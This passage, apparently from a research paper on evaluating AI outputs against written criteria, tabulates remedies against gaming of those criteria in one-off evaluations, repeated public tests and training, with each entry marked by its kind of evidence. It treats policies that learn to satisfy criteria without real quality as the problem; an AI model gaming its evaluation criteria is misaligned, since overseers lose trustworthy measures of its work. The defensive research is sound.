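In a one-off evaluation, the models can't adapt to the verdicts. In a repeated public test, developers can learn from each round, and in training the policy adapts continually. In the table, H marks entries supported by experiments with human raters, J marks those supported by experiments with judge models, and R marks those supported by reasoning alone.

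| Remedy | One-off evaluation | Repeated public test | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence outside the output | Require raters to check sources, and say which ones count (H) | Check a fixed share at random (R) | Use broad tests, not a few simple ones (H) |
| Varying the criteria | Little benefit (R) | Draw from a larger list each round (R) | Drop 30% to 50% at random, which slows gaming (J) |
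| Revising the criteria | No need (R) | Revise between rounds, though scores will be harder to compare (R) | Revise after each stage, but keep the meaning (J) |
| Attacking the criteria first | Fix any that a bad answer can meet (J) | Repeat before each round (R) | Do it before training, but expect less benefit with stronger policies (J) |
| Separating the best answers | Useful if all the candidates are strong (R) | More useful as models improve (R) | Write criteria from comparisons of very good answers (J) |
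| Reserved holistic check | Compare its verdict with that of the criteria (J) | Keep its results from developers between rounds (R) | Use it rarely, mainly to decide when to stop (R) |
| AI help for raters | Show evidence without a verdict (H) | Test again as raters gain practice (H) | Keep some unassisted ratings for comparison (R) |
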